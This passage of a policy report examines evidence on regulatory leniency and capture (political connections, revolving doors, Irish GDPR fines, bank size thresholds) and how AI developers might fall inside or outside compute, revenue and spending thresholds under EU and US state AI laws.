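Heitz, Wang and Wang (2021) dealt better with the problem that companies choose their connections. *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* examines how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its state and local counterparts enforced the Clean Air Act against public companies from 1980 to 2010. The main comparison includes only companies that had donated to candidates in congressional races decided by less than five percentage points. The outcomes of such close races depend partly on luck, and so does which donors end up connected to a member of Congress.

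Suppose two companies each back ten candidates in close races, and eight of the first company's candidates win but only three of the second's. Heitz and her co-authors would give the companies win ratios of 0.8 and 0.3. If the first company then pays lower fines, its better electoral luck is a plausible cause. They also compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting traits such as its industry.

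Across 4,805 annual observations, connected firms were no less likely to be investigated, but they received fewer and smaller penalties. A one-standard-deviation rise in the win ratio, about 0.32, was associated with total penalties about 4.4% lower, which would save a company about $44,000 on $1 million in penalties. That saving is a small share of the fine, but a company's political action committee can give a candidate only $5,000 per election, so the donations might still pay for themselves.

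Air monitors within two miles of connected firms' plants showed no clear difference for any of seven pollutants, so lower pollution does not seem to explain the firms' lighter penalties. The benefit was larger for firms connected to powerful politicians and for firms that mattered to their politicians, such as those with headquarters in the same state. A firm's penalties rose when a politician it had supported lost office.

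The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The estimate for total fines barely reaches conventional statistical significance (t = −1.98), though the separate estimates for federal fines and for state and local fines are stronger. Most companies paid nothing in a typical year. To include those zeros, Heitz and her co-authors added one to each amount before taking its logarithm. With so many zeros, the resulting percentage depends partly on whether fines are measured in dollars or thousands of dollars.

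Heitz and colleagues also examined special elections, which fill seats that become vacant unexpectedly. Firms whose candidate narrowly won had penalties about 59% lower than firms whose candidate narrowly lost. In the main sample, firms that backed only winners had penalties about 13% lower than firms that backed only losers. The special-election figure comes from just 27 close races and 773 observations, so it would be unwise to rely on it. They acknowledge that their results may not apply to private companies or to other kinds of environmental penalty.

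### Two examiners for the same bank

State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered American banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; final version 2014) used this rotation to compare how the two sets of examiners rated the same bank from 1996 to 2010. The schedule is set in advance, so a bank can't arrange for the more lenient examiner to come when it is in trouble.

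Examiners rate a bank's soundness from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Federal examiners issued 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, with state examiners issuing the rest. State examiners partly reversed this by issuing 55% of the upgrades. On average, a bank's rating therefore rose and fell as federal and state examiners alternated.

CSBS (2012), the professional association of state bank supervisors, objected strongly to the first draft in a letter to the economists. It pointed out that state and federal examiners share information throughout and often agree on ratings together. It also rejected the assumption that the harsher rating must be right, since local examiners may know things about a bank that federal examiners don't. The later version partly answers these criticisms by showing that the results held when the economists left out the larger banks that state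 and federal examiners examine jointly.

*Inconsistent Regulators* also looked for signs that the state examiners had been too lenient. States with a wider gap between the two sets of ratings had more bank failures. A bank with a gap one standard deviation wider than average was about 40% more likely to become a "problem bank" later. But examiners define a problem bank as one they rate 4 or 5, so this test uses ratings to predict other ratings. The bank failures are more independent evidence, but they show only a correlation across states. The published version of the paper says only that inconsistent supervision "may" make regulation less effective.

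The most likely explanation is local economic interest, as state examiners may have feared that a harsh rating would reduce local jobs or lending. The gap between state and federal ratings widened by about 50% when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher. Resources also mattered, since states that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard.

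The economists found no support for corruption or the revolving door as explanations. Agarwal and colleagues said in their January 2012 draft that industry capture could explain some of the differences between states, but they dropped this claim from the 2013 version. State examiners were also about 30% more lenient, relative to federal ones, with a bank one standard deviation larger. Influence could explain this, since large banks pay state regulators higher fees, but concern for jobs or the difficulty of understanding a complicated bank could explain it equally well. Most of the banks were small, though, with average assets of roughly $100 million to $160 million at the start of the period.

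An anecdote from the financial crisis shows how a company's importance can win it treatment that ordinary firms don't get. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) quoted minutes from November 2008, when the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) was considering a rescue of Citigroup. The bank had a middling rating of 3 for liquidity, its ability to pay what it owed on time, although its federal supervisor was close to shutting its national banks because they were running out of funds. The FDIC's chair, Sheila Bair, asked how this could be. The supervisor's head, John Dugan, replied that the rating took the rescue's expected effect into account. Bair answered that supervisors certainly didn't rate other banks that way. State supervisors had an interest in shifting criticism to Washington, and officials in a panic may have had good reasons not to publicise Citigroup's weakness.

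### Does the revolving door make officials lenient?

Officials often leave to work for the industry they oversaw, or for the law firms that represent it. Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door* cites a count by the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, of 789 notices over five years from former SEC staff who planned to represent clients before the agency. Such counts don't show whether the prospect of such work changed how officials did their jobs.

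The best evidence that influential firms get lighter enforcement comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. In their working paper *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (2018, revised 2024), Tabakovic and Wollmann linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later employers, mainly law firms that file applications for inventors. Supervisors review junior examiners' decisions only lightly, and experienced examiners can earn far more in private practice.

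Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, a difference of about 8 to 12 percentage points in the grant rate. Tabakovic and Wollmann's strictest test compared an examiner's decisions on the future employer's applications with the same examiner's decisions on everyone else's, adjusting for the fact that some firms generally file better applications. Applications reach examiners more or less at random within a technical field, so examiners couldn't easily pick the strongest ones from firms they liked.

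Several results count against the explanation that examiners favoured firms, and later joined them, because they respected the firms' work. Examiners were also more generous to other firms in their future employer's postal district, and those firms might have hired them too. The favouritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to work later, but examiners who stayed at the office were not.

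The public appears to have lost out as well. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common though imperfect measure of quality. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that an unspoken understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't prove that anyone made a bargain. Examiners who later became patent practitioners handled only 7% of the applications, so the effect on the whole patent system was much smaller than the effect on the favoured firms.

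*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over accounting misrepresentation between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC had been more aggressive on average, as measured by outcomes such as how much money the SEC recovered, whether it named the chief executive as a defendant, and whether criminal proceedings followed. However, there was some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. The lawyers and cases weren't randomly matched, so the most capable lawyers may simply have received the strongest cases and the best job offers.

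The difference arises partly because the employers benefit from different things. A law firm that files patent applications benefits directly when an examiner approves one, while a firm that defends companies against the SEC wants lawyers who know how to win, and may even get more business when the SEC is tough. An SEC lawyer's results are also public, whereas an examiner's individual decisions attract little attention.

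The same person can show both kinds of behaviour. For example, an official might recover 80% of investors' losses in each of 19 cases, but only 40% in a twentieth case against a company where she hopes to work. Her average is 78%. If her colleagues average 70%, she is tougher than they are overall, but more lenient in the case where she had a personal interest. The two results are compatible because DeHaan and colleagues mainly compared lawyers with one another, whereas Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare decisions by the same person about different firms.

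The evidence from banks has the same limitation. Agarwal and colleagues used online CVs to calculate the share of each state's examiners who later found jobs in finance. States with a higher share were stricter, the opposite of what a simple revolving-door theory predicts. But a state average can't show whether an examiner went easy on the particular bank that later hired her. They also used the share as a measure of examiners' quality, and good examiners may be both stricter and more likely to be hired.

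CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) surveys other work and likewise reports that the revolving door is more desirable at some agencies than at others. A ban on later employment is therefore a blunt remedy. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against reading their results as a case for "cooling-off" periods, which make officials wait before taking certain jobs. Such rules might discourage talented people from joining an agency, and the hope of a better job may make officials work harder even if it also biases them.

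### Ireland and the technology companies

The closest precedent for regulating a few very large technology companies is Ireland's enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018. When a company operates across the EU, the authority in the country of its main European establishment normally takes the lead. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has that role for Meta, Google, Apple, TikTok, LinkedIn and several others. Many of these companies are important employers and taxpayers in Ireland, so Irish officials could have the same kind of local interest as state bank examiners.

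The Irish commission must show its draft decisions in such cases to the other national authorities concerned. If they object and the two sides can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national authorities, issues a binding decision. Outsiders can therefore compare the fine a regulator planned with the fine it imposed after its peers intervened.

| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
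|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach (2020) | €135,000–€275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, transparency (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, personalised advertising (decided December 2022) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Meta, data transfers to the United States (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

Eight of the nine disputes that the board settled this way by the end of 2023 concerned Irish drafts. Ireland is the lead regulator for so many of the biggest companies that it would have had more disputes than most countries even if it were no more lenient. But in all four cases in the table, the final fine was well above the Irish proposal.

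The disagreement was partly about law. In the Facebook case, the Irish commission accepted that Meta could in principle treat personalised advertising as part of its contract with users. The board rejected this and required a fine for processing the data unlawfully. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice, ruling in a separate German case, also read the contract justification narrowly. The Irish view was probably wrong, but it may have been a good-faith mistake. In the transfers case, the Irish commission wanted to order Meta to stop sending data to the United States, which could have cost the company more than a fine.

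Critics also complain about delay. The privacy group noyb organised the complaint behind the Facebook case on the day the GDPR took effect, and the Irish commission decided it more than four and a half years later. The commission has a heavy caseload, with about 11,000 new cases from individuals in 2024 on top of its large inquiries. Its leaders have argued that big investigations must be thorough and fair to survive in court, and that Ireland has imposed a large share of all GDPR fines.

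The fines partly support that defence. The commission's main fines against technology companies between 2020 and May 2025 total about €4 billion, more than any other EU authority has imposed. But the €1.2 billion fine, which the commission hadn't wanted to impose, is almost a third of that. More recent decisions are better evidence for the defence. Other authorities raised no objections to Ireland's proposed decisions, which led to fines of €310 million for LinkedIn in 2024 and €530 million for TikTok in 2025. The commission may have become stricter after its peers overruled it, or the earlier disputes may have settled the difficult legal questions.

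As of early 2026, companies had paid only a small fraction of the €4 billion. Under Irish law, a fine isn't due until a court has confirmed it or decided the company's appeal. In February 2026 the Court of Justice allowed WhatsApp to challenge the board's 2021 decision directly and sent the case back to a lower court, so even the first of the very large fines remained in dispute. A new EU regulation will set deadlines for cross-border investigations starting in April 2027.

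The Irish case also involves the revolving door, this time from industry to regulator. In October 2025 Niamh Sweeney, who had held senior public-policy posts at Facebook and WhatsApp, became one of the country's three data protection commissioners. Privacy campaigners objected, but the appointment is too recent to explain any of the decisions in the table, and a former industry employee might know better than most where to look for violations.

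The Irish drafts are fairly good evidence of leniency, at least until 2023, but weak evidence of capture. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would also have to show that the low proposals were caused by the companies, rather than by caution about appeals, a lack of resources or an honest reading of the law.

### What carries over to AI

Researchers won't be able to repeat most of these studies on AI developers. A regulator overseeing ten large developers for five years would produce 50 annual observations, whereas Heitz and colleagues had 4,805. Statistical uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so with similar data it would be about ten times as large (√(4,805 ÷ 50) ≈ 9.8). Their t-statistic of 1.98 for total fines would drop to about 0.2, which is indistinguishable from chance. Their method could reliably detect the same political advantage only if it cut fines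 by more than a third, rather than 4.4%.

Researchers may also have no unconnected developers to use as a comparison. Nearly all the largest AI companies lobby, and their products and sizes differ so much that no two are a close match. For many years, a finding that an AI regulator treats connected and unconnected firms equally would therefore be weak evidence of impartial enforcement.

Findings from other industries are a better guide to how favouritism might work in AI regulation than to how large it would be. In the Clean Air Act study, connected firms faced as many investigations as others but smaller penalties, so counting an AI regulator's investigations could miss the favouritism entirely. Outcomes, particularly settlements, matter more. Gordon and Hafer's argument about the threat of a fight also seems to apply, since the largest AI developers can afford longer legal and political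 battles than almost any nuclear utility could.

Local economic interest is a particular concern in California, where the attorney general enforces the law against companies that employ many residents and pay substantial taxes there. The European Commission doesn't depend on any one country's economy in the same way. But it alone supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, so no board of other regulators can order it to raise a fine, as happened with the Irish drafts. The EU's Court of Justice can increase a fine on appeal, but a company that is happy with a small fine has no reason to appeal.

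When it comes to the revolving door, AI regulators resemble both the patent office and the SEC in some ways. Very few companies are potential employers, and an official who tests a developer's model may hope to work for that developer. If that official alone decides whether a worrying result goes in the report, the patent evidence is the better guide. A lawyer who brings a prominent case against a developer is more like the SEC lawyers, and winning might improve her job prospects.

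These studies are also relevant to the fear that large developers will use regulation against smaller rivals. Most of them compare how regulators treat two groups of firms, without establishing which group received the correct penalty. Lighter penalties for connected companies also put their competitors at a relative disadvantage. If a large developer can settle an AI violation quietly while a start-up pays the full fine for the same conduct, weak enforcement helps protect the large developer from competition by the start-up.

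## How can a large developer fall outside a threshold?

A developer that the law doesn't cover doesn't need a lenient regulator. Coverage depends on a count of computing operations that each developer makes for itself. The three American states also use revenue, and in Europe coverage depends partly on the Commission's judgment. A rich company may fall outside for innocent reasons, such as an efficient training method. But companies can also lobby over each definition, as American banks did when Congress regulated them by size.

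### Counting the operations

By the usual rule of thumb, 6 × N × D, a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

If a developer trains a model with 9.6 × 10^25 operations, it uses nearly ten times the EU's threshold but 4% less than California's. If it then uses a further 10% on later training, the total rises to about 1.06 × 10^26. The model then exceeds California's threshold only if the law counts the later training.

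The training that follows pre-training could realistically add a further 10% of compute. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. Developers then fine-tune it on smaller, selected sets of examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards the better attempts. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites industry estimates that these later stages take 10% to 20% of a model's training compute, up from about 1% when governments first introduced compute thresholds.

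The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion parameters per token, its training would take 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than even the EU's threshold. An estimate based on its advertised size would be ten times the actual figure.

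A developer can also work from its hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is each chip's peak speed, and U is the share of that speed they achieve on average. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second. If 30,000 of them run for 94 days at 40% of peak, the total is again about 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At 45% it would be 1.08 × 10^26, so whether California's law applies can depend on an engineering detail that few outsiders learn.

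### What Europe and California count

Under the EU guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. SB 53's total is also cumulative, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes, so the extra 10% in the example counts under both sets of rules. The two differ more in how much detail they give.

| Activity | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
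|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer** | Counted | Counted |
| **Generating synthetic training data** | Counted, unless the data is publicly accessible | Not mentioned |
| **Training a large "parent" model that helps to teach a smaller one** | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| **Safety tests and failed experiments** | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| **Modification by another company** | That company becomes responsible if it uses more than a third of the original compute | No set fraction |

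Synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model, can matter a great deal. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training on it takes six. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model uses it to generate 10 trillion tokens of worked answers, keeps the best 1 trillion, and trains on those. Generating the answers takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and training on the selected ones takes 2.4 × 10^24.

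If only training counts, the total is 9.84 × 10^25, just below California's threshold. If generating the data counts too, the total is about 1.06 × 10^26, which is above it. The EU guidelines count the compute used to generate all of a developer's private data, including data it discards. Under California's definition, a developer and the attorney general could disagree about whether to count data generation.

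In distillation, a developer uses a large parent model to train a smaller one, which can acquire much of the parent's ability. EU rules don't count the parent's training compute toward the smaller model's total. If the parent took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the smaller model's own training took 5 × 10^24, the smaller model falls outside the law's presumption of systemic risk. Compute used to generate private training data with the parent still counts, but it is usually far less than the compute used to train the parent.

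The EU is generous to companies that modify someone else's model. They normally become responsible for it as providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional circumstances. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the limit for modifying it is roughly 1.27 × 10^25. A company could therefore spend 1.2 × 10^25 on modifying it without normally becoming a provider, although a model trained from scratch with the same compute would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. The Commission set the limit as a fraction because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the limit for models with systemic risk falls to a third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

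The guidelines treat a model as the same model through everything its original developer does to it after the main pre-training run. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) notes that earlier drafts would have treated a model as distinct after a large enough change by the original developer. The final approach makes it harder to stay below the threshold, since compute accumulates over the model's whole life. But it may also delay the law's effect. Models on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and that grace period covers them throughout their lifecycle. A developer could therefore argue that it still covers a much-improved version of an old model.

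A model may also fall outside the EU rules because its developer never places it on the European market. The guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A model that a company uses only for its own research would probably fall outside the rules. California's law goes further because it covers a developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

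The EU guidelines aren't binding. They describe how the Commission will read the Act when enforcing it, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### Why outsiders can rarely check the figure

Developers estimate their own compute. In the EU they may use any method, as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP might have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. A developer that notifies the Commission must give its estimate to two significant figures and explain its method. But a developer whose estimate is below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission, which may therefore never learn of the closest cases. The AI Office can request a model's technical documentation, which must include the compute used, but it first has to suspect that something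 is worth checking. California doesn't require developers to include the compute figure in the reports they must publish.

Outside experts have little information about training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, found no standard method for measuring compute across different kinds of model. Of the leading companies that had recently released reasoning models, only China's DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training. Much of the study's guidance is based on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

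Published estimates also tend to leave out compute that the laws count. The law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* says they typically cover only the final pre-training run and omit earlier tests and later fine-tuning. An outsider who correctly estimates a model's pre-training compute at 9 × 10^25 operations may therefore still be wrong about whether California's law applies.

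Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report two compute estimates, one based on hardware and one on parameters. They suggest treating a more than tenfold gap between the two as evidence of a violation. That would expose a crude lie, but it couldn't settle a dispute over a 10% difference. Officials could also look for models that perform suspiciously well for their reported compute, or ask cloud companies how much a customer used. But the AI Act doesn't clearly let them demand cloud records, and some of the largest developers run their own data centres. An employee who has seen the real figures may be the best check, which makes whistleblower protection especially important here.

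### More capability from less compute

Even an accurate count of training compute can be a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. But GPT-5 was clearly better at tasks such as mathematics and programming. Epoch argued that OpenAI had gained more by expanding reinforcement learning on a smaller model than it could have by repeating an enormous pre-training run. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so Epoch's conclusion is an informed estimate.

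Such a reversal matters because some duties apply to each model separately. California requires a report for every new frontier model, but a successor trained with less than 10^26 FLOP wouldn't need one, however capable it was and even if the developer's older models had crossed the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan give another example from OpenAI, whose small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1's release. They think it unlikely that any of the "mini" models had reached 10^26 FLOP. Reasoning models also do better with more computing time per question, which none of the laws counts.

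Training methods keep improving too. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms for language models are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall to a sixteenth in three years. An ability that initially took 10^26 FLOP would then take about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold.

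Even so, the largest developers may still be covered by the laws. Erben and colleagues observe that the industry has tended to use its efficiency gains to build larger models, and Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs in the generation after GPT-5. A fixed threshold therefore identifies the companies at the frontier reasonably well, but it is much worse at identifying every model above a given level of danger, because smaller companies can reach that level later with less compute.

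### Revenue, spending and affiliates

The American states' revenue test is easier to verify than a compute count. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes that the test includes the revenue of the developer's affiliates. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A laboratory with no sales of its own is therefore a large developer if it belongs to a large technology company. If that company holds only a minority stake and doesn't control the laboratory, its revenue doesn't count, even if it supplied most of the money for training.

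Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a developer with revenue of $300 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 wouldn't count as a large developer until the start of 2028. AI companies can grow that fast, so a successful newcomer may become subject to the heaviest duties a year later than the public would expect.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the cost would have been calculated from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". The bill would also have covered some models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

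Under a cost test, a drop in the price of computing can exempt a model that is just as dangerous. At 40% of peak speed, an H100 chip needs about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, the training run costs about $140 million and the bill would apply, but at $1.40 the same run costs about $98 million and falls outside it. A revenue test avoids this problem, but it measures commercial success, which isn't necessarily related to risk.

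### Who can move the line or override it

In the EU, the Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. They argued that the current figure covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that officials should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. These experts were giving their own view, which doesn't bind the Commission. Their argument is sensible if the AI Office is short of staff, but a developer just above the current threshold would also want a higher one. An outsider who saw only the new number couldn't tell whether it came from good advice or lobbying.

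Regulators could also tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. Erben and colleagues warn that this would encourage strategic disclosure. If the largest known run were 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. A developer that announced a run of 2 × 10^27 would raise the threshold to 2 × 10^26 and could free its own smaller models from the presumption of systemic risk.

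California's threshold is harder to change. The state department that reviews the definitions each year can only offer guidance, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. The Legislature has to pass any change, which is slower but requires a public vote by lawmakers.

The Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold and exempt individual models above it. If it designates a model below the threshold, the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. To get an exemption, a provider must show that its model isn't among the most advanced, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safety measures don't support an exemption, since the Commission regards them as a way of managing a risk that still exists. The standard for "most advanced" rises over time, so a model that qualified when it was new may have a good case for removal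 a few years later.

None of the three state laws gives officials such a power, so the attorney general cannot use them to act on a dangerous model from a developer that has never crossed the threshold.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball, who later joined the White House's science and technology office, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, think the whole approach has the wrong starting point. They propose entity-based regulation, which would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. This approach would avoid most of the disputes about counting.

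Disputes over which models a compute threshold covers could get much worse. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether compute counts twice when a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, and what counts as training if a model continues to learn after its release. A developer might also use a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then use that design to train a new model below the threshold. States could answer these questions differently, so a model might be covered in one state and not in another. Companies would have a reason to keep models just below the threshold, and officials would use scarce time auditing training practices without making anyone safer.

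Some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. An entity-based law, which regulates companies rather than individual models, could require a company to report regularly on all its important risks, and nobody would have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one.

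A company might try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that there are so few frontier developers that this would be obvious. They seem right about subsidiaries, but their sample definition is easier to exploit in another way, because it covers only research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broad abilities comparable to human thought. A company could argue that much of its spending had a narrower purpose, or that its new data centres were general infrastructure.

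The more serious problem is that a spending test misses capable developers that spend little. If dangerous abilities become cheap to develop, the greatest risk of a biological attack might come from a model well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they don't have a very good answer to this, but argue that the leading companies would still need special rules.

The three state laws already move partly towards this approach. A model's compute brings a developer within the law, but the safety framework also covers matters such as internal governance and security. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of mixture a reasonable intermediate step. Switching fully to a spending test would ease the concern that the rules will crush newcomers, because a high threshold would exempt them. It would do less to address the concern that large developers will weaken the rules, because they could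 ask legislators to raise the threshold.

### What happened with bank size thresholds

Ball and Ramakrishnan point to banking as an industry where regulation by company size is normal. Banking also has a long record of how companies respond to size thresholds. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra duties on American banks with more than $10 billion in assets and much stricter ones on those with $50 billion or more.

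Christa Bouwman, Shuting Hu and Shane Johnson found in 2018 that banks just below these thresholds slowed their growth after the act passed. But Hailey Ballew, Michael Iselin and Allison Nicoletti found that banks approaching $10 billion became more likely to buy other banks, which could take them well past the threshold and spread compliance costs over a larger business. A threshold can therefore slow some companies' growth and push others to merge, which supports the concern that regulation favours the biggest firms.

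Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao used the cluster of banks just below the thresholds to estimate what the rules cost, since a bank will give up more growth to avoid a more expensive rule. They concluded that the costs were substantial but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates, which is a good reason to treat AI developers' claims about compliance costs with some caution. The study would be hard to repeat for AI because banks of every size file regular financial reports, while a developer just below a compute threshold usually doesn't have to disclose its total compute.

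Medium-sized banks campaigned for years to raise the $50 billion threshold for stricter rules under the Dodd-Frank Act. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, told a Senate committee that his bank, then approaching $50 billion, didn't pose systemic risks and that the stricter rules would burden it needlessly. In May 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion, with support from both parties. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the act is named after, had also called $50 billion too low, although by 2018 he sat on the board of Signature Bank, which stood to benefit from the change.

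Silicon Valley Bank's parent company grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, staying above the old threshold and below the new one throughout. Rising interest rates then cut the value of the bank's bonds. Depositors became frightened and withdrew their money, and the bank failed on March 10, 2023. Signature Bank failed two days later.

The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its own role first blamed Silicon Valley Bank's directors and managers for failing to manage basic risks. It also found that supervisors hadn't grasped how serious the bank's weaknesses were and had been too slow to make the bank fix them. It criticised the looser rules that followed the 2018 law and a change in supervisory policy that made staff less assertive. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022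 and about 17% short in February 2023, which would have given supervisors an earlier and clearer reason to act.

According to the review, the old rules might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient. Randal Quarles, who had led the Federal Reserve's supervision when it loosened the rules, rejected the criticism of those changes. The review didn't attribute the 2018 law to Silicon Valley Bank's lobbying. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, there is clear evidence of what the industry wanted, fairly good evidence that the public lost protection, and much weaker evidence that lobbying caused the change.

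In 2018, Congress let the Federal Reserve keep stricter rules for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, but in 2019 the Fed chose lighter rules for most of them. Similarly, the European Commission's power to designate a model below the compute threshold protects the public only if officials are willing to use it.

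## How have large developers shaped the AI rules?

Most attempts to influence AI policy happen in private, so Wei and colleagues asked people close to the process which channels of influence the industry was using. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do |
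|---|---|---|
| **Agenda-setting** | 15 | Steer officials towards certain problems and solutions |
| **Advocacy** | 13 | Meet, brief and entertain policymakers |
| **Academic capture** | 10 | Fund university research or supply the computing it needs |
| **Information management** | 9 | Withhold some facts and publicise others |
| **Status** | 7 | Rely on executives' prestige and technical reputation |
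| **Media capture** | 7 | Influence press coverage |

Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured, though many worried about how much influence companies had. The majority feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that barriers to entry don't matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The other said that developers did not yet have a successful business to protect. That reason has weakened as the leading developers' revenues have grown.

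The counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. Wei and colleagues picked the interviewees for their expertise and through referrals, so the sample isn't random. They didn't approach anyone who was working for a company developing general-purpose models at the time, and only four of the interviews were with Europeans. The interviews also predate all the American state laws on large developers, which is probably why enforcement came up so little.

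Before California, New York and Illinois passed their laws, some experts worried that companies' voluntary policies, such as the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic published in 2023, were setting the agenda for regulation. Another suggested that large companies might want to write their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up. The three states' laws now mainly require developers to publish and follow safety frameworks of their own design. Legislators may have copied the companies' approach because the companies wanted it, or because nobody had a better one.

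### Who brings evidence to regulators

Companies can also influence federal agencies through public comments, which anyone may submit when an agency proposes a rule or asks for information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests for "information capture" in comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Information capture occurs when an industry gains control over a decision by supplying more technical material than anyone else can.

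The analysis covers 2,664 of 13,698 comments, mainly because it excluded those under two pages. A language model extracted every source that each comment cited. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while one of the same length from a university or a civil society organisation cited nine or ten. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which usually speak for businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did.

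Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but they found no reliable difference between types of commenter. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 38 organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and only 10 of those 38 were businesses.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. That seems right given their evidence, but citations are an imperfect measure of information. A developer can describe its own unpublished test results, which officials can't get elsewhere, without citing anything. The study also doesn't measure whether any comment changed a rule. Tran and colleagues mention separate research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change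 to the binding text. Developers may do their more effective lobbying outside the public comment process.

### Foundation models in the EU AI Act

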